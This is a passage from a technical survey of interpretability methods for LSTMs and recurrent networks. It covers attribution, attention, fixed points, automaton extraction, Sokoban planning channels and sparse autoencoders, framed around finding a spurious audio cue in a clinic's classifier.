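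Completeness alone does not determine how to divide the credit among inputs. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths from baseline to input also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues, who had argued from axioms that the straight line is the natural choice, give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change assigns half to each. They call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the claims that integrated gradients is unique, and supply further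 axioms that do single it out.

### Relevance through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score itself backwards, rather than a derivative. Each unit k divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

```
relevance j receives from k = a_j w_jk / (sum of all a_j w_jk + ε) × R_k
```

Here a_j is an input's value, w_jk its weight, and ε a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

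This rule works for sums, but an LSTM also multiplies signals by gates. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) assign all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that gates control the flow of information but aren't information. They also derive this assignment by expanding the product around the nearest point where it is zero. At that point the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged, so the gate's first-order term is zero. The derivation is exact if no tanh is applied to the signal and approximate if one is.

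The three-step cell from the first section shows what the methods do with a memory. Its final output was 0.527. With the gates held at their actual values and a baseline of zero for the candidates, the contributions of the three candidates are:

| Step | Gradient times value | Integrated gradients and LRP | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.384 | 0.510 | 0.511 |
| 2 | −0.017 | −0.022 | −0.021 |
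| 3 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.397 | 0.527 | 0.528 |

Gradient times value leaves a quarter of the output unattributed because of the tanh. The other methods give nearly the same results as each other, because the calculation does not yet involve choosing how much of the output to attribute to a gate.

Now suppose the hum acts only through the input gate, which is 0.9 when the hum is present and 0.1 when it is absent. The voice produces a candidate of 0.8, so the cell stores 0.72 with the hum and 0.08 without it. LRP assigns all 0.72 to the voice and nothing to the hum. Integrated gradients assign 0.32 to the hum and 0.40 to the voice, using a baseline with neither sound and assuming that the gate and the candidate rise in step. Removing the hum alone lowers the stored value by 0.64. An examiner who relied on LRP would therefore miss this kind of shortcut.

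Other researchers have tried giving the gate half of the relevance, or a share in proportion to its value. In tests by Arras and colleagues, these rules did little better than chance at finding the words that affected an LSTM's predictions.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, the method that Murdoch and colleagues introduced, is specific to LSTMs. It runs the network forwards while splitting every cell state and hidden state into two parts:

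```
h_t = β_t + γ_t
```

The part β comes only from a chosen word or phrase, and γ is everything else. Multiplying the final layer's weights by β at the last step gives the phrase's contribution to the score.

To keep the parts separate, the method has to split the output of each tanh and σ. For two terms y₁ and y₂, it averages the effect of adding y₁ first and of adding it second:

```
part due to y1 = ½ [tanh(y1) + tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]
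```

When a gate multiplies a candidate, the product of the two sums has several terms. Terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to β, while terms that mix the phrase with other inputs go to γ. If the hum opens a gate for the voice, the hum's β is therefore zero for that product, as with LRP. But the examiner can compute β separately for the hum and the voice and subtract both from the total. Apart from what the biases contribute, the remainder roughly measures the interaction.

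*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) uses the same decomposition to measure how strongly words interact. It warns that the decomposition is only an approximation, and that the credit given to the interactions is another source of error.

The strength of contextual decomposition is that it scores phrases. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", the other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried gave "favorite" a negative or neutral score. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. The researchers also compared its word scores with the weights of a simple linear classifier and found a correlation of 0.76 on film reviews, against 0.72 for integrated gradients. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object that agreement with the linear classifier is a poor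 test because the classifier ignores word order, which the LSTM can use.

### Influence paths

An attribution to an input doesn't show how the input reached the output. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, split the gradient by route. By the chain rule, it is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it:

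```
influence = sum over paths of (product of ∂(next node)/∂(node) along the path)
```

The nodes can be whole gates and states or single units. In the example network, a marker of +1 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 through the first cell and 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05 through the second, for a total of 0.40. In the equal-weights network, the two paths contribute 0.25 and −0.25, for a total of 0. Someone who inspected only the largest path would report a shortcut that doesn't exist, so the total has to be computed before examining individual paths.

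Lu and colleagues studied the language model in which other researchers had found the two units that track grammatical number, 776 and 988. Their baseline replaced the subject with a vector halfway between its singular and plural forms, so that only its number changed. Their score was the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one.

The same path carried the most positive influence in every type of sentence. It runs from the subject through the first layer's candidate, cell and output into the second layer's candidate, then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb. When a singular subject came directly before the verb, this path carried 47% of the positive influence. When a prepositional phrase came between them, it carried 10%, out of 6,946 paths. Units 776 and 988 again stood out within the path. Both mattered for singular and plural subjects, whereas ablation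 had tied each unit to one grammatical number. Lu and colleagues suggest that setting a unit to zero, as the ablation study did, may not be neutral.

They also tested the path by fixing gates and candidates at their average values. With a prepositional phrase before the verb, the intact model chose the right form 87% of the time. Disabling the subject's path reduced this to 51%, about chance, so the model needs the path. Keeping only that path gave 70%, and the loss of 17 points suggests that the other paths together matter, although the researchers call their combined contribution insignificant. Disabling the equivalent path from the noun in the prepositional phrase raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the model also relies on that noun, even though it should be irrelevant.

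The number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between input and output, so the method suits a sentence with a few words between subject and verb. It suits a recording of 200 frames only if the examiner chooses a few paths in advance.

Occlusion, which replaces the input at one step with zeros and measures the change in the score, is a common point of comparison. Arras, Osman and colleagues give the costs of most of these methods:

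| Method | Cost for T steps | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | The score is nearly linear in the input |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 1,000 times as much | The baseline is neutral for the question asked |
| LRP | One forward and one backward pass | Gates deserve no credit |
| Contextual decomposition | T forward passes | Splitting the nonlinear functions into sums loses little |
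| Influence paths | Grows exponentially with T | A few paths carry most of the influence |
| Occlusion | T forward passes | The network handles a blanked step sensibly |

### Why early inputs fade

In an LSTM, the relevance that LRP assigns to an earlier candidate shrinks with the product of the later forget gates. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive this and conclude that only the most recent steps receive relevance unless the forget gates are close to 1. This fading is correct on the direct path, because an input should receive little relevance if the cell has lost 99% of it.

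The fading is misleading when the network has passed the information through h and the recurrent weights instead. LRP then redistributes relevance through a weighted sum at every step, and the biases absorb some of it. If they absorb 5% at each step, about 8% of the relevance is left after fifty steps, even if the network has copied the information perfectly.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) tests an extreme case, an LSTM built by hand. The network reads a string of letters and outputs whether the string contains certain pairs in order, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". At every step, it clears its cells and computes their new values from the previous hidden state and the current letter. Gradient times input and LRP attributed the output only to the last letter, although the output also depended on earlier letters.

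Researchers who can retrain the network may avoid some of these problems by simplifying it. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose an LSTM in which the forget gate is always 1, candidates are always positive, and the current input enters only through the candidate. Relevance then has a single direct route back to each input, but the network can no longer discard information stored in its cell state.

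Attributions can remain large for distant inputs. Kratzert and colleagues applied integrated gradients, with 1,000 integration points, to the LSTM they had trained on the snowy river basin. Because they had centred the weather data on its average, their baseline of zeros represents a year of average days. In summer, only the last 10 to 20 days noticeably influenced the predicted flow. During the spring melt, the influence reached back 140 to 150 days, to about when the snow began to build up. They also applied the method to the snow cell's value and found that sunshine lowered it. A hydrologist would expect this pattern, but the exact number of days depends on a threshold that the researchers chose by eye.

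A cue that is present throughout a sequence can also be hard to see in a plot of attributions. Suppose the voice's 0.3 comes from three frames of a recording, and the hum's 0.4 is spread evenly over 200. Each voice frame then gets 0.1, and each hum frame gets 0.002. On a coloured plot the voice stands out and the hum is invisible, though the hum contributes more to the prediction. The examiner has to add up the attributions over time for each frequency band or other input channel, and then compare the totals.

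### The dispute over attention

Many LSTM classifiers have an attention layer, which gives each step a weight. The weights α₁ to α_T are positive and add up to 1, and the final layer reads the weighted average of the hidden states:

```
score = w · (α_1 h_1 + ... + α_T h_T)
```

A high attention weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word mattered to the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention layers don't provide meaningful explanations.

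In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights independently of the rest of the network, though a real network computes them from its states. Finding a second set of weights also doesn't prove that the first was a bad explanation, since a prediction can have more than one explanation. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give the same predictions with different attention, they seldom got weights as misleading as Jain and Wallace's. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed the experiment with alternative weights but partly accepted the one on correlations.

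Tutek and Šnajder (2020) explain in *Staying True to Your Word* why so many different weights can work. Each hidden state of an LSTM mixes its own word with the words around it. If all the states held the same values, any weights that add up to 1 would give the same average and so the same score. Trained networks come fairly close to this. In an LSTM that sorted news articles into two categories, the final layer gave the right category an average probability of 0.89 when its input was a single state.

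Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. In a film review classifier, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 10 points without the penalty and by 56 points with it, so the weights had become much more important to the prediction. With the learned weights left in place, the penalty lowered the score by only about one point. They don't claim that this is enough to make the weights trustworthy.

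The mixing of inputs is a strong reason not to rely on attention weights when looking for a shortcut. If the hum at the start of a recording is stored in every later state, a high weight on a vowel at frame 150 may reflect the hum rather than the vowel. Attention weights also have no sign, so they don't show which label a step supports. Tutek and Šnajder describe work by Pruthi and colleagues in which a network kept its accuracy while training steered its attention away from chosen words, so a network could use a biased cue and give it hardly any attention.

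Gradients can recover some of the information missing from attention weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment by Serrano and Smith in which attention weights combined with their gradients ranked words better than the weights alone. Attributing the score directly to the inputs is better still, because it includes the paths through the cell and hidden states that attention weights leave out.

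### Tests with known answers

On real data, a strange attribution may result from a flaw in the attribution method or in the network. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know which inputs the network uses.

Arras, Osman and colleagues trained one-unit LSTMs to add or subtract two marked numbers in a sequence. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion, LRP and contextual decomposition all did nearly perfectly. On subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, only gradient times input and LRP did. Hao compared methods on the letter-pair network described above and on a second one that solves the same task by counting. He repeatedly removed the letter with the highest attribution until the string no longer contained a pair, so a good method should need to remove less of it:

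| Method | Subtraction: attribution on the two numbers | Counting network: share removed | Cell-clearing network: share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 98% | 66% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | not tested | 48% | 95% |
| LRP | 99% | 64% | 96% |
| Contextual decomposition | 49% | not tested | not tested |
| Occlusion | 25% | 62% | 53% |

Random order required removing 96% of the string, and the best possible order required removing 43%. Integrated gradients were close to the best on one network and close to random on the other, although the two networks give the same answers. Occlusion was the worst method on subtraction and the best on the cell-clearing network. Arras, Osman and colleagues think it failed at subtraction because the LSTM had never been trained on a sequence with only one marked number.

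In a third network, which matches brackets, the units were so saturated that every gradient-based method, including integrated gradients, gave every input a score of zero. Hao set his networks' weights by hand and made many of the gates almost fully open or shut. Gates in trained LSTMs are often less extreme, so his results show that these failures can occur but don't establish how common they are.

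*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail et al., 2020) tested many methods on synthetic series with known informative variables and time steps. The methods generally failed to identify both together, in LSTMs and in other networks. Scoring each time step first, and then the variables within it, improved results substantially. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) found a flaw in how later work had compared methods for time series. Removing inputs that raise the model's score together with inputs that lower it lets the two effects cancel, which penalises methods that find both kinds. With measures that avoid this, ordinary integrated gradients did better than several newer methods, and taking the order of the time steps into account improved them further.

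Planted shortcuts more closely resemble the spurious correlations an examiner needs to find. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2021) added words to training texts so that they predicted the label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest in LSTM and BERT classifiers. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even with the simplest shortcuts. They recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

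*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested whether explanations help users who don't already know which cue to look for. The study trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue and tested three kinds of explanation, including attribution. None was effective at revealing a cue that the user did not already suspect, especially one that isn't visible as an object, such as a blurred background. Attribution also sometimes pointed to the cue in models that didn't use it. These were image models, but a steady hum in audio is similar to a blur in that it has no location to highlight.

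People also read too much into single examples. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, started from one film review in which a transformer's attribution for "memorable" was 0.48. Across the test data, only 3.1% of more positive words scored at least that high, though a reader might conclude from the review that they all do. For the rule to be right 90% of the time, it had to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be informative.

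### Choosing a method

Integrated gradients are the best default for an LSTM. They assign attribution to inputs that act through gates, and they have done well on time series and on Hao's counting network. The examiner should use at least two baselines, including one that lacks the suspected cue, and check that the attributions for each baseline sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on that baseline. The examiner should then total the attributions by input channel over many sequences.

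LRP takes so little compute that it is worth running alongside. If the two methods disagree about a cue, the cue may be acting through a gate, and contextual decomposition can help measure the interaction. If the gradients are close to zero everywhere but the network is confident, its units are probably saturated, and occlusion is the better choice, with a realistic replacement instead of zeros. Influence paths are worth computing only on short sequences, once the total attribution shows that the cue matters. No conclusion should rest on attention weights or a single heat map.

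If tracing finds no spurious cue, the examiner should check that result on a copy of the network, as with a negative probe result. Here the copy must depend on the cue, not just store it, so the examiner should plant a cue in the copy's training data and confirm that removing it lowers accuracy. The planted cue should have the same form as the one the examiner fears, which for the clinic is a faint continuous tone rather than a click.

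## Reconstructing the mechanism of a whole network

An attribution measures how much an input affected one prediction, but doesn't give the rule the network used to make that prediction. An examiner who knew the rule could work out how the network would treat a recording that doesn't exist yet, including one in which the hum doesn't match the diagnosis. Researchers have tried to recover such rules by mapping how the whole hidden state changes over time, by finding a small state machine that gives the same answers as the network, and by reading the weights.

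### States that barely move

A fixed point is a state that does not change when the network receives a neutral input. Fixed points are a good first guide to what a network can store, because a state that does not change can hold information for a long time.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, searched for fixed points in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They looked for states h that minimise

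```
q = |h − F(h, 0)|² / N
```

where F is the network's update, 0 is the neutral input and N is the number of values in the state. For an LSTM, the state has to include c as well as the hidden state, because both pass to the next step. The researchers started the search from many states that the network had visited, and kept about 500 results with q below 10⁻⁸.

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly. If Δh is the distance from the fixed point, then

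```
Δh_t ≈ J Δh_(t−1) + K x_t
```

J holds the derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and K holds the derivatives with respect to the input. A displacement along an eigenvector of J keeps its direction and only changes in size, by a factor of the eigenvalue λ at each step. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps a shrinking displacement takes to fall to 37% of its original size. It is about 9 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9, 99 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999.

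Unlike a product of forget gates, J includes the indirect paths through h and the matrices R. Suppose each cell of the example network keeps 0.9 of its own value at every step and also receives 0.1 of the other cell's value:

```
J = | 0.9  0.1 |
    | 0.1  0.9 |
```

The eigenvalue is 1.0 along (1, 1), where the evidence lies, and 0.8 along (1, −1), where the marker lies, so after ten steps all of the evidence and 11% of the marker are left. An examiner who looked only at the 0.9 would expect both cues to fade to 35%. If both cues arrived ten steps before the end, the score would be s + 0.04m, and the network would make no mistakes.

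### A running total of good and bad words

In the LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. The fixed points lay along a single curve. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

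Researchers call such a row of resting states a line attractor. The final layer's weights also pointed along it, so the LSTM was essentially keeping a running total of good and bad words. The same mechanism appeared in GRUs and two other recurrent designs, and on three sets of reviews. However, one ungated network developed an unstable oscillation.

The account is incomplete. The linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step, and the errors built up, so a linearised copy classified reviews much worse than the LSTM did. A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". The researchers suspect an additional mechanism for negation, because the gated networks scored a few percentage points higher than a classifier that only counts words. Their results support this clearly only for Yelp, where the LSTM scored 95.1% and the word-counting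 classifier 93.4%. On the IMDB film reviews, the word-counting classifier scored higher, with 88.5% against the LSTM's 86.9%.

For someone looking for a shortcut, the most useful product of this analysis is a ranking of inputs. If r is a slow direction, ℓ is the matching left eigenvector (scaled so that ℓ·r = 1) and w holds the final layer's weights, the lasting effect of an input x on the score is approximately

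```
effect of x ≈ (w·r) × (ℓ·Kx)
```

with one such term for each slow direction. The examiner can compute this for the entire vocabulary without collecting a single review, sort the words, and look for ones that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a restaurant chain.

A person has to read that list carefully. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose their positive and negative words by the weights of the word-counting classifier, so a spurious word that predicted the label would also have counted as positive or negative and been fully consistent with their account.

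The factor w·r is also easy to forget. If both cells of the example network keep their values indefinitely, the marker enters the direction (1, −1) equally strongly whether the final weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.5 and 0.5. Only w·r differs. It is 0.8 with the first pair of weights, where the network has the shortcut, and zero with the second, where it does not.

A continuous cue, such as a hum present in every frame, needs a different search. For the sentiment networks, using the average word vector as the neutral input made no difference because that average was almost zero. A constant hum is not neutral and may move the fixed points. The examiner can search once with the hum as a constant input and once without it, then compare the scores of the states the network settles into.

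### When the resting state is uninformative

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione et al., 2025) describes networks in which a search for fixed points misses most of the mechanism. The researchers fed random noise to recurrent networks without gates and trained them to match the output statistics of a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities.

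Without input, the trained networks always settled at the same single point, not at a different fixed point for each hidden state, as one might expect. With the noise switched on, the network's state moved around a closed loop. It stayed for a while in one region, where one output was likely, then crossed quickly to another, where a different output was likely.

To map the loop, the researchers started many short runs from each place and counted the steps until the most likely output changed. The change took more than eight steps in the slow regions and fewer than two in the crossings. The areas in between were "kick zones", where a small push could start a crossing.

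In a network of 150 units that imitated a two-state process, two groups of three "kick neurons" started the crossings between regions of the network's state space, one group for each direction. Two larger populations accumulated noise and drove the kick neurons. Silencing the kick neurons, or cutting off the noise that reached them, kept the network's state in its current region, while doubling their activity made it overshoot. Similar changes to units outside the noise-accumulating populations did not disrupt the switching. This account is therefore well tested, though it covers small networks without gates.

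An examiner who looked only at the network's behaviour at rest would have concluded that it could not remember anything, so examiners also need to map how its state moves on real recordings.

### Extracting a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a limited number of states, a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a label for each state. Two states are enough to track whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. If an LSTM behaves like a small automaton, the examiner can read the LSTM's complete rule from a diagram of that automaton.

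In 1991 and 1992, Giles and colleagues proposed extracting automata from recurrent networks by clustering their hidden states. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), the method did very well on networks trained on simple artificial languages such as the Tomita grammars, seven languages made of 0s and 1s. In 1996, Casey proved that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language of this kind must organise its states to match the language's automaton. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between this early work and current research on the circuits of large language models.

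Omlin and Giles described a standard procedure in 1996:

1. Divide the range of every unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the state space into boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial state, feed in each possible symbol, and note which boxes the network reaches.
3. Do the same from each new box, using the first state found in it, until no new boxes turn up.

Each box becomes a state of the automaton. With eight units and two intervals per unit, there are 256 boxes. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) joins an LSTM's c and h into one state, so a layer of 128 units has 2²⁵⁶ boxes, or about 10⁷⁷. Clustering the states that the network visits gives far fewer automaton states, but the examiner must choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few will merge states that the network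 treats differently.

A simpler method works when many different strings leave a network in the same state. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that track whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. It treats the network's hidden state after each string as a state of the automaton, and merges states that have the same values.

### Learning the automaton from queries

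In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) avoided fixing the boxes beforehand. They used L* (Angluin, 1987), an algorithm that builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. The first asks for the label of a particular string, which the examiner gets by running the network. The second asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, for a string on which it fails.

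Nobody can compare an automaton with a network on every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues compared the automaton proposed by L* with a second, rough automaton. They made the rough one by dividing the network's state space into a few regions. Whenever the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton differed from the network, they returned the string to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton differed, they split one of its regions in two.

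The method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars from a GRU in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments on GRUs and LSTMs trained on random automata, it recovered the exact target language 36 times, within a limit of 30 seconds per network. The approach Omlin and Giles suggested, which divides every unit's range into two intervals, didn't finish within 1,000 seconds on the researchers' networks and often produced more than 60,000 states.

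Two versions of the example network show what an automaton can reveal about a shortcut. Suppose the network reads one symbol for the evidence and then one for the marker, and only complete sequences get a label. The table gives the label for a marker of +1, then for a marker of −1:

| Evidence | Final weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Final weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positive | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
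| Faint positive | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |
| Faint negative | +1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Clear negative | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits, so it merges rows with the same entries. The diagram shows the shortcut clearly: in the network that uses it, faint positive and faint negative evidence lead to the same state, and the marker alone determines what happens next. In the network with equal weights, the marker changes nothing, even though the cells store it. A probe would find the marker in both networks.

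### Errors behind a perfect test score

On real networks, the counterexamples can be more useful than the finished automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. It generated each one in less than four seconds, while testing random strings for 400 seconds found no such error.

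The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so they couldn't reveal a mistake that the generator's strings never triggered. The researchers call such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores. But their method did not explain the mistake. After 178 seconds, it produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. An examiner would have to work out from the counterexamples which cue the network was using instead of the @ sign.

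Extraction also struggles with networks that count. A finite automaton can't count without limit, so it can't exactly match a network that does. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings with balanced brackets, nested up to 11 deep. Each counterexample added one level of nesting to the automaton L* was building, which had reached eight levels when the extraction ended. Extraction still revealed an error in the GRU, because one counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

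The main obstacle for the clinic is that the method needs a short list of input symbols, while an audio frame can take endlessly many values. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite input sets, but first tests it on the Tomita grammars, which are very different from speech. The examiner could also reduce the recordings to a few symbols, such as "hum" and "no hum", but would have to suspect the hum already.

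### Reading the plan of a Sokoban player

The most detailed account of a trained LSTM's mechanism is of the Sokoban-playing network in which Bush and colleagues used probes to find plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans directly from the network's channels. A channel is one hidden unit repeated with the same weights on every square of the board. The network has three layers of 32 channels each and runs through them three times before each move.

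The researchers inspected every channel by hand. Then they changed channels according to their labels and counted how often the agent made a different move that they had chosen:

| What the channels represent | Number | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future moves of the agent | 10 | 53.2% |
| Future moves in several directions combined | 29 | not reported |
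| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | not reported |
| No label | 21 | not reported |

The agent's channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had made similar changes in the same network along probe directions. At best, these changes succeeded in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Reading channels directly therefore works much better for the agent, but the difference for boxes is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

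The first three groups in the table make up the 59 "path channels". To test whether these hold the plan, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current view of the board. Erasing all 59 this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing a random 37 of them cut it by 41.3%, and erasing the network's 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%. The last two tests erased the same number of channels, so the difference must come from what the channels hold.

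That result only measures how much the channels matter for memory. The 37 others include the eight next-move channels, which control the agent almost completely. Erasing their past values does little harm because they compute the next move afresh each time.

### From channels to weights

Labelling the channels made it possible to interpret the weights between them. Each channel receives input through 3×3 kernels, grids of nine weights that cover a square and its neighbours. Some kernels extend a planned path by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

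Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network. When they forced the negative values at obstacles to be positive, the network failed to retract the path in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold the next few moves. The researchers think the second figure is lower because negative values also have other functions in those channels, which they didn't filter out. In another test, they multiplied the weights that maintain the state by 1.2, and the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level it had previously failed.

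The researchers also found something close to a shortcut in the weights. The network normally chooses the shorter of two routes, but nothing in the path channels measures length. Paths grow one square at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first and is chosen. When the researchers started the network with routes of 13 and 7 squares, each missing its last two squares, it chose the longer one. Like other shortcuts, the rule "take whichever path connects first" matches "take the shorter path" in ordinary play but fails when the shorter path no longer connects first.

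The main analysis covers one training run. The researchers checked four more runs with an automatic labelling method, which recovered the hand-labelled movement channels in the original network with an F1 score of 73.7%. The method found 28 to 36 planning channels in these four networks, compared with 38 in the original. All four had the kernels that extend paths, and most of them clearly showed the suppression between directions. These results support the general mechanism, but not the label of any particular channel.

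Several features of this network made it unusually easy to interpret. Each channel is a map that a researcher can lay over the board to see whether it marks the path of a box. The researcher can then check this reading by playing the level to the end, which shows where every box went. A kernel has only nine weights, and they have a spatial meaning, such as "copy the value from the square on the left". By contrast, a clinic's LSTM with 128 units has 65,536 recurrent weights, and its units have no spatial layout. Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that an ordinary LSTM may learn a different kind of algorithm.

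Even here, the researchers can't explain a behavior that would worry an examiner. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network picks, regardless of which plan is better.

### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

When a network's units are hard to read and there is no board to compare them with, a sparse autoencoder can propose directions to look at. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each state from a few entries in a large dictionary:

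```
a = TopK(E h + b)
h ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + ... + a_n d_n
```

The vectors d are the dictionary's entries, or atoms, and each is a direction in the state space. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, b and the atoms to make the rebuilt states as close as possible to the real ones. There are usually more atoms than units, so superposed features may each get their own atom. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder can be trained without choosing a property in advance.

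The atoms may not match the cues an examiner cares about. The example network has only eight different final states, one for each combination of label, clear or faint evidence, and agreeing or disagreeing marker. An autoencoder with eight atoms, only one active at a time, can rebuild these states perfectly by giving each combination its own atom. No atom then represents the marker alone. Separate atoms for evidence and marker would need to be active together, so a strict limit on active atoms favours atoms that represent combinations. Barez and colleagues list further problems with sparse autoencoders, including atoms that never activate, duplicate atoms, and atoms that change from one training run to the next.

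### Memories in the form of a matrix

An ordinary sparse autoencoder suits an LSTM, whose cell state is a vector. Some of the newer recurrent layers keep a matrix S instead. In the layer called Gated DeltaNet, each word updates it as follows:

```
S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ
```

The gate α fades the old memory, the bracket removes some of what the network stored under the key k, and the last term writes the new content v under that key. The product k vᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is k_i times v_j. It has rank 1, meaning all its rows are multiples of one another. Later steps retrieve the content with a query vector.

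*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts every atom in its autoencoder to rank 1, the same form as the network's own writes. A 128×128 atom then takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Without this restriction, an atom could be any matrix and might mix several writes, so replacing a single write with it would be hard to interpret.

Young trained these autoencoders on the memories of a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 passages of web text. To test them, he replaced one of the model's writes with the most active atom and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the final predictions were closer to the intact model's than when he deleted the write. A random atom of the same strength usually did worse than deletion.

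Deletion is a fairly weak baseline. In layer 9, the median disturbance to the predictions was 63% smaller with the atom than with deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 it was only 27% and 29% smaller. The atoms therefore capture part of what a write does, but often not most of it.

For the 0.8-billion-parameter model, a formula also predicted how an atom would change the score of a given next word. The formula multiplies together the forget gates since the write, the match between the atom and the query, and the match between the atom and the word. Its median R² was 0.98 over eight atoms.

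Young reports four failures:

- In a version of the model with 4 billion parameters, atoms beat deletion in only 48% of positions, no better than chance.
- The formula did not work for that larger model or for Mamba-2, a recurrent model with a different update.
- Atoms of rank 2 brought only a small improvement.
- Edits that steered the small model's text had no effect on Mamba-2.

The failure on the larger model shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee that the atoms correspond to what the network writes. The autoencoder had rebuilt that model's memories more accurately than the small model's.

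When Young retrained the autoencoder with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms recurred. The language model was the same each time, so the variation came entirely from the autoencoder. If one dictionary has no atom for the hum, another might have one. One of the larger model's dictionaries contained no atom that clearly separated names from other words, and boosting its best candidates didn't change how many capitalised words the model wrote. So a missing atom is very weak evidence that the network doesn't use a cue.

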